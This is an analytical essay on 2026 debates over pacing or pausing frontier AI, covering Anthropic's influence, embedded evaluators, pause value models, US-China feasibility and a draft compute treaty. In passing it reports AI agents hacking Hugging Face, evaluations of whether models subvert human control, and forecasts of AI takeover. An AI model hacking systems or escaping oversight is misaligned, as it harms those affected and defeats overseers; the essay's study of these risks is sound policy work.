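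Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead other companies and governments to act too. When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the company planned to use the evidence to persuade them. In February 2026 it conceded that this had mostly not happened, because its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. Rivals followed Anthropic in writing policies, but that didn't produce the agreement about danger that a joint slowdown would need.

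A company that others imitate can also lead them to lower their standards. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, GovAI's researchers worried that companies which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The revised policy also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any rival's more effective protections where the cost is comparable, so rivals can raise Anthropic's standards if it keeps that commitment.

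A more recent test is the promise that Amodei and Altman both made on 12 September 2026 to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive such access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

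OpenAI's version gives evaluators much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

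The programme still has some substance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to subvert human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

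Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's and in almost the same words, so he was probably responding to it. But OpenAI attributes the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that both companies signed. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Outside access had begun months earlier, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic probably made OpenAI act sooner or promise more, but we can't tell how much OpenAI would have done anyway.

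Evaluators have already improved public scrutiny of Anthropic. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. NPR reports that the assessment prompted calls to regulate recursive self-improvement. This is roughly how Amodei says public scrutiny should work.

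However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it gives a company at the frontier more reason to withhold information from rivals just when the public most needs to know what the company is doing.

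### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz's main objection is that even if every rival copied Anthropic, they would still not be safe. He considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Anthropic is racing both to build superintelligence and to raise safety standards, and he argues that it draws rivals into both races. If the standards are too low to prevent a catastrophe, the result is faster development with little added protection.

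Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei largely about how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he grants that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. He thinks they are much harder than that. Rivals copying Anthropic's policies would not settle this question, because a dozen companies could adopt the same policy and all lose control of their systems. The practices rivals have copied so far have only had to work on models much weaker than superintelligence.

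Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's influence for a different reason. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself on terms that suit Anthropic and that it can revise when they become inconvenient. Someone who agrees with Karpf could believe that Anthropic makes its rivals safer and still object to Anthropic's leaders deciding how much safety is enough.

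Karpf's example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because governments require it. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

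OpenAI's restrictions support Karpf's view that companies will narrow a voluntary promise when it becomes awkward. But METR's finding about Anthropic's speed embarrassed the company while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, so evaluators without legal power aren't useless. OpenAI's terms also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should slow the revolving door. In November Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. That would meet part of Karpf's objection, although a lab would still have helped write the rules.

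### Joining without much confidence

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 with much less confidence in the company than Amodei has. He thought the company had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, humanity's extinction or disempowerment. He also thought that even the best available plan for superintelligence amounted to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the safety problem in time.

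He joined mainly to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited him unusually well to this work, which implies he would be hard to replace. He also expected to learn how his ideas about AI safety would work in practice, which would be useful even if he later left.

Carlsmith himself raised a serious objection to the job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would help little. Building a model that obeys an instruction not to take over the world is much harder than writing the instruction. He gave this argument some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

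He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm because a frontier lab can, for example, study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish the findings and support regulation with unusual credibility. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned that this thought experiment could mislead, because Anthropic has absorbed so much of the AI safety community's talent, and its staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist.

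Carlsmith was wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at great cost to its business. Amodei has since defended the company's record by listing costly decisions, among them delaying the Mythos model, supporting a California safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He was answering nine criticisms of Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published in October 2026, which covered its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its weaker safety policy, among other things. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. None came close to crippling the company, so they aren't evidence of what it would do in the situation that worried Carlsmith most.

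Carlsmith's case shows that someone can join a lab without believing in the Race to the Top. He only needed to believe that his own work would help more there than elsewhere, and he wasn't sure of that either. He said that if he turned out to be wrong, he hoped to admit it and leave.

### Evidence or selection

Amodei calls the question of whether to work in AI at all "haunting". People who answered it differently didn't found AI companies, so a survey of founders would find great confidence in their own influence even if they had no influence. Because of this selection effect, the confidence of Anthropic's founders is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks, though they may be right.

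A simple model shows how much people who start AI safety labs can overestimate their own effect. Suppose a thousand people consider starting a lab to make AI safer. The labs' true effects on risk average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each person guesses their own lab's effect with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point, and goes ahead if they expect to cut the risk by more than 1 point. About 240 people start labs. On average, each expects to cut the risk by 1.8 points but actually cuts it by 0.9, and about 12 percent of them increase it.

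In this model, confidence is still some evidence, because the founders do better than the people who stayed out would have, although they achieve only half of what they expect. A would-be founder who understood this could halve their estimate before deciding and be right on average. But if every lab's true effect were zero, the founders would still expect to cut the risk by about 1.5 points, and their confidence would not be evidence of any effect. We need records of what labs changed to tell these two cases apart. Amodei has said that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but he has the strongest motive to believe that.

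People inside a lab may also grow more confident after they join. Carlsmith expected his colleagues to influence his views, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He had published his main views on AI beforehand, so others can see whether his views shift. But he declined to promise they wouldn't, since he might learn something that justified a change.

The same selection effect applies to campaigners, because people who think protests and lobbying are useless mostly don't organise them. The confidence of those who do is therefore inflated too, and Meindertsma's hope that "we can pause" deserves as much scepticism as Amodei's belief in the Race to the Top. Campaigners for a pause also have fewer successes to cite, since no government has yet imposed a pause. When Amodei endorsed pacing in September 2026, he credited faster AI progress and the Hugging Face hack rather than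 the protest marches past his competitors' offices.

Campaigners can even disagree about whether their influence is good or bad. Amodei has argued that calls for extreme action lead to a backlash against AI safety. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with political and economic interests in AI, though he too thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake.

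Outside pressure on a specific point has a better record. Calvin criticized Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He had already opposed an attempt to block state laws in 2025, so Calvin may not have changed Amodei's mind, but the timing suggests that the criticism had some effect on what Anthropic asked for.

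Overconfidence does different damage among campaigners and lab founders. Campaigners whose protests achieve nothing have mostly wasted their own time, while a founder whose lab fails to make its rivals safer has still added a competitor to the race. A campaign can also do harm, but only if it has some influence, for instance by winning a halt that careful companies obey and careless ones ignore.

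## How much safety a pause would buy

Ann thought that if a campaign got all developers, careful and careless, to stop building more capable models, the risk of catastrophe would fall by 10 percentage points. Ben thought it would fall by 20. Neither said where the number came from. If everyone stopped work for two years and then carried on as before, the same danger would arrive two years later. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on what people do with the time, and any harm the pause causes has to be subtracted from it.

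### What people would do with the time

The main use of a pause is alignment research, and how long that takes depends on who does it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says he thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly. He hopes AI systems can do most of the work, in which case a few years might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even the best human minds today could solve it, and would use the time to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it means improving biological brains.

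A pause that relies on automated safety research can't shut down all AI work, because the research needs computing power and access to the strongest existing models. Some of its findings will also help make models more capable. Supporters of a pause would therefore write quite different rules depending on whether they want a few years of automated research or decades of human research.

Governments and companies could also use the time. Amodei wants the public to have longer to debate how society uses AI. Labs could better protect their models from theft. Parrack (2026) says in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that they are not on track to stop a hostile state from stealing them. These measures could reduce the risk even if nobody understood alignment any better, for example by keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. But legislatures are slow, so a delay of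 a few months would help security teams more than lawmakers.

Researchers could also study the models that already exist. This possibility changed Amodei's mind about the value of extra time. In September 2026, he wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time gained. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

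He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes right and wrong, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei is right that researchers have more to study now than in 2023, when they had nothing like the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face. But superintelligence would also differ from today's models, and a technique that works on a model people can outwit may fail on one they can't. Someone who thinks that difference is very large could repeat Amodei's bacteria argument in 2026.

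### Waiting for better models to study

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 for a pause that would begin only when a model reached a dangerous level on standard tests. A test might check whether the model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Development would resume once the developer had shown that the danger would not arise. Shah preferred this to an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

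His main reason was that a later pause would give researchers more powerful models to work with. He also thought that clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer, and that more of them would support a rule against building dangerous AI than a ban on all progress. He added that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change his view, because his view depended on whether pausing led to a better result than not pausing.

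Much of this plan is now out of date. The more capable models that Shah wanted to wait for now exist. He expected the usual objections to a pause to weaken over time, partly because progress would slow, but it has sped up. Test results have also been less clear than his plan required. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

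There may also be little time left to start a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Jurkovic (2026) writes in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence might arrive by early 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe.

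Shah's concern about timing still matters. The June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early pause would come at a time when safety efforts achieve relatively little, and might not add any time to the critical period. The essay favours measures that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on computing power or a variable-rate tax. Someone who believes Christiano's dates would reply that the critical period has begun.

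### One or two years, or many

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

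Amodei and Lifland have partly different targets. Amodei's year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, while Lifland asks how to make it very small. Amodei also writes in his November essay that the right choices could make the risks very small, but he doesn't say how long that would take. Amodei says little about international agreements, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

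In a simple model that treats the target and the speed of progress separately, the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share removed each year | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 10 years | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 0.02% | 4.3 years |
| A fifth | 12.8% | 2.1% | 13.4 years |
| A tenth | 16.2% | 7.0% | 28.4 years |

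If the top row is right, a two-year pause would cut the risk by three quarters, as Amodei hopes, but reducing it to 1 percent would take more than four years. If the bottom row is right, two years would cut the risk by less than 4 percentage points, and reaching a very low risk would take almost three decades.

Safety research may not progress this steadily. If safety depends entirely on one discovery that is ten years away, a two-year pause would provide almost no safety benefit, while a ten-year pause would provide nearly all of it. People who expect this have good reason to want a pause that ends when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date.

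Lifland and his colleagues describe a long slowdown in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which an international agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world followed this plan, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his August 2026 interview. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

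Kokotajlo's 15 percent is the risk with a long slowdown, while Amodei's 25 percent is his overall estimate, made without expecting one. Kokotajlo must therefore think the risk on the current path is considerably higher than 15 percent. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, so both men rely on their judgement of how hard the problem is.

### How much time the proposals would gain

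It is easier to estimate how long a rule would delay AI than how much safer the delay would make it. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A regulator could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project estimated how long such rules would delay two milestones. One is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would match the best human researchers and fully automate AI research and development. The other is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

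| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

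Lifland describes the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as highly uncertain medians from wide ranges of possible results. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. The project thinks the last row is slightly too low.

Research continues during a 60-day wait, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for the project's estimates.

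They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he says would help so much. If safety work halves the risk each year, a four-month delay would lower a 20 percent risk to about 15.9 percent. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the same delay would lower it to about 19.3 percent.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50, but thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85, and that the driver needs to stop. Slowing to 50 would help a driver who could see far enough ahead to brake. Häggström's conclusion depends on his belief that researchers can see almost nothing ahead, which Amodei would dispute because he thinks they have a great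 deal of evidence.

Stronger measures would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. In their example, a company now uses 64 percent, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress expected once AI improves itself.

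Progress would slow by less than the cut in computing power. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would progress about six times more slowly through this period, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Larsen and Dean think even their extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more lasting.

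### How a pause could backfire

A pause could also increase the danger, most obviously if somebody else kept going. Carlsmith cites an estimate that developers' improvements halve the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A project with a hundredth would need nearly four and a half years.

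The estimate has a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for each halving of the computing power needed, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could need between about 17 months and almost four years to catch up. A pause might slow these efficiency improvements by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, while AI systems that do research might speed them up. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but that keeping them in place for decades would be very hard. That is the biggest problem for people who think safety research needs decades.

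Rivals that are already close would need much less time. Parrack says the United States leads China in AI research by only a few months but has about nine times as much computing power. He argues that it could therefore slow its research and still keep up with China. This is an argument for pacing, because extra computing power doesn't advance research that has stopped completely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

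Research could also move to less careful developers. Governments can find large data centres fairly easily, but a few people improving algorithms in secret are much harder to detect. If responsible labs obeyed a ban and secret projects didn't, the first superintelligence might come from people who had never shown anyone their safety work. Watching researchers closely enough to prevent this could also be dangerous. Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it might concentrate power in a single project or a dominant country.

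Even if everyone obeyed a pause, developers could make a sudden jump once it ended if companies had kept acquiring chips or researchers had kept finding better methods. People call this stored-up potential an "overhang". *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, points out that a limit on training would lead to rapid progress later only if the limit suddenly ended or somebody evaded it, and only if progress could then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit. Governments could avoid much of the danger by lifting the limit gradually.

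*Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum discussion of the long-slowdown plan, uses the term "dry tinder" for the risk that, if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. One commenter questions whether speed is such a large part of the danger, since people might know much more about alignment by then. That would depend on how long the agreement lasted, because people would have learned little in the first year but perhaps a great deal by the tenth.

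Whether a pause is worth trying depends partly on how likely it is to collapse. Suppose a pause that held would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10, while one that collapsed would raise it to 40. The possible loss is twice the possible gain, so the pause reduces the expected risk only if the chance of collapse is below one in three. If researchers learned enough before the collapse to limit the risk to 25 percent, the pause would be worth trying as long as the chance of collapse was below two in three.

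Some critics of a pause expect AI progress to rebound once it ends, but wolajacy (2026), a forum writer, argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investors would lose confidence and progress would be hard to restart. The same pause could hardly lead to both an immediate rebound and decades of stagnation. If wolajacy is right, the main harm would be the loss of AI's benefits, and safety researchers would have more time than they asked for.

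### Equal estimates, different values of time

Two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20 percent could disagree by more than 11 points about how much a two-year pause would reduce it, even if both assumed full compliance. If one expects safety work to halve the risk each year, the pause would remove 15 points. If the other expects it to cut the risk by a tenth each year, the pause would remove only 3.8. If both also expected the pause to add 5 points of risk by backfiring, only the first would want it. Someone who doubts that two years would help might still prefer a very long pause to continued development.

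Amodei and Lifland are a poor test of how often this happens, because their estimates probably aren't equal. Lifland and his colleagues predicted that the present race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which sounds much worse than Amodei's 25 percent chance of things going really badly.

Amodei's history is better evidence. He put the risk at 25 percent in September 2025. When he endorsed pacing a year later, he gave no new figure, but he had come to believe that extra time would be useful, and he wanted AI development to slow down. He also cites faster progress and the Hugging Face hack, so that belief doesn't fully explain his support for pacing.

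He still opposes stopping, but not because he thinks extra time is useless. Carlsmith, who puts the risk in double digits, also thinks an ideally coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, but he works at Anthropic. Both men value extra time about as much as many campaigners do, but they doubt that rival governments would agree to a pause and keep to it.

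## Whether a coordinated global pause is feasible

People who call a global pause infeasible may be doubting American law, Chinese politics or the ability of inspectors to find computer chips. A pause that stopped every leading developer would seem to need five claims to be true:

- Companies may lawfully agree with each other to stop.
- The United States would require its companies to stop, so that none could back out.
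- China would join.
- Each side could verify that the other was complying.
- The pause would last long enough to make AI safer.

Suppose someone gives each of the five claims a 70 percent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so that person can think each claim is likely and still think a pause is unlikely.

But one event could make all of the claims more likely, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an AI accident bad enough to frighten every government, and that each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true after such an accident and a 45 percent chance without one. Each claim still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 0.5 × 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.018, or about 40 percent.

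If one claim is true, another can also become less likely. China might refuse inspections strict enough to catch cheating. If its chance of joining were 60 percent when verification works, and higher when it doesn't, keeping its overall chance at 70 percent, the chance that all five claims hold would fall from 17 percent to about 14. If the United States required a pause by law, companies would not need to agree on one among themselves, and the chance that the other four claims hold is 24 percent if they are independent.

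### Whether companies may agree to stop

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rival companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are therefore taking a legal risk, although a company that decides on its own to slow down has made no such agreement.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

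Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply.

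The suit threatens a private agreement to pause much more than a public law requiring one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to the companies deciding among themselves, and said that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety. Still, the case gives lawyers at all four companies a reason to keep their executives from discussing a pause with the other companies.

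The government could remove this obstacle or make it worse. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Whether a private agreement is practical therefore depends largely on what the US government wants.

### Whether the United States would require it

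Leicht and Singer wrote that, as of September, President Trump had indicated he was not interested in a slowdown and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. They think the government would have to remove the legal barriers, write any industry agreement into law so that nobody could defect, and then try to extend it abroad.

A few months earlier, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how slow politics is, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

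The executive branch can move faster than that. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. This is good evidence that Washington can interrupt a frontier lab's business, but weaker evidence that it would halt development, since a company that can't sell one model can still train the next.

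The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not require a halt either. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company can still change its mind.

The legislation Amodei proposed in November would go further by letting the government block a company from training a frontier model, or from using one internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this, although he expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Bernie Sanders would go further still and make the most advanced AI illegal. A government that judged every frontier training run too dangerous could use Amodei's law to stop them all, although the law itself would not impose a pause.

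An American pause is therefore unlikely under the present administration, but a frightened president and Congress could order one without inventing anything or getting other countries' consent.

### Amodei's position on stopping

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down much more than about stopping. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that others were bound to find it. He expected authoritarian countries to keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. But he also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, given stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

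By September he wanted a slowdown. The last step of his plan was to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not happen in order and that some might be much harder than others.

In November he gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": the benefits of AI, his belief that people can build it safely, and his concern about authoritarian rivals. The first two would count against a pause even if every country kept to it. But by December he was willing to support a verifiable global freeze that included China, so his doubts about China are probably his main reason for opposing a pause.

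### The limit set by China

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because the Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed down any more.

If American companies had a six-month lead over China, they could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year. Either way, they would finish level with China and six months behind where they would otherwise have been. As long as China continues at full speed, they can spread this delay over a longer period but can't increase it without falling behind.

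The total delay grows if China slows down too, for instance because it has fewer American advances to copy. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at three-quarters speed, the American lead would last two years, and the United States would gain a year of delay.

Six months is a reasonable estimate of American labs' lead over Chinese labs. In November 2026, a commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, compared models on a capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162. The first American model to beat that score had come out on 23 April. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between the best internal models could be larger or smaller. Abu Baker concludes that American labs could slow down for a month or so without waiting for China.

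Amodei thinks losing the lead would be disastrous. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that if those projects avoided the risks, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument incomplete. A country can lead in AI models but lag in factories, energy or robotics, so a few months' advantage on a test wouldn't necessarily bring military dominance. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he writes about China, that AI will obey the government that owns it. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and China has as much reason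 to avoid building it as the United States does.

Amodei sees the short American lead as a reason to slow down only a little. Lifland agrees that the lead is short, but he wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the lead, so he sees it as a reason to include China in the slowdown.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. According to Lifland, the pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement to slow down. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

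Pausing first would be a believable signal from the United States because it requires a sacrifice. A government that only wanted China to stop would be unlikely to halt its own companies first. But every month of pausing shortens the US lead, so if talks fail, the United States has less time for careful work at the end.

Whether pausing first is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of an agreement and how much risk it adds if talks fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting one is 5 percent if American companies keep racing during the talks. Suppose too that a pause followed by failed talks would add 2 points of risk, after allowing for anything researchers learned in the meantime. Pausing first is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an agreement above about 21 percent.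 If a failed pause would add only half a point, that threshold falls to about 10 percent.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first responded to the American calls for a slowdown by describing them as "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer report. Leicht and Singer see this as partly a reaction to the prospect of the United States containing China's economy, and think the position may change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, also thinks China has to become properly afraid.

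Relations between the two governments improved somewhat later in September. During a state visit hosted by President Trump, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could be used to share the kind of evidence that might change Chinese officials' minds, though it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

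People who want an agreement disagree about how to get one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage over China. Amodei likewise wants to keep restricting exports of AI chips while seeking coordination. In May 2026 Anthropic said that democracies had a substantial advantage in computing power and that their task was largely to avoid squandering it. Lifland, by contrast, would offer China restraint before China had promised anything.

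A large American lead in AI, meant as leverage over China, could provoke it instead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. China might see such a lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act. But an American pause is also risky, because China could welcome it and use it to catch up. Neither approach has been tried on superintelligence, so supporters of each are relying on their judgement of the Chinese government.

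Each country could also see a freeze as a loss. China would have to stop while its models were behind. The United States would give up its technological lead, a drawback listed in the most detailed treaty proposal.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the full text of a proposed treaty for a coordinated global pause. It is one of the agreements that Lifland suggests the United States should seek. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and hold the first seats on its executive council.

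The treaty's main limits are on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model and the number of chips in one place.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

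These limits are low enough to ban training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The limit on chips makes the ban on large training runs easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level. But they could reach the level that needs approval in about a week, so small secret projects would still be possible.

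The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. The drafters dislike this but consider it necessary, citing evidence that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year.

### Whether anyone could verify it

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. The drafters propose tracking sales, requiring owners to report their chips, watching for unusual electricity use, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, and few companies make them, so a large secret data centre would be hard to supply.

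Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. The treaty would allow running existing models but not training powerful new ones, and both use the same hardware. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually distinguish the two. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centres, which both governments would probably consider sensitive.

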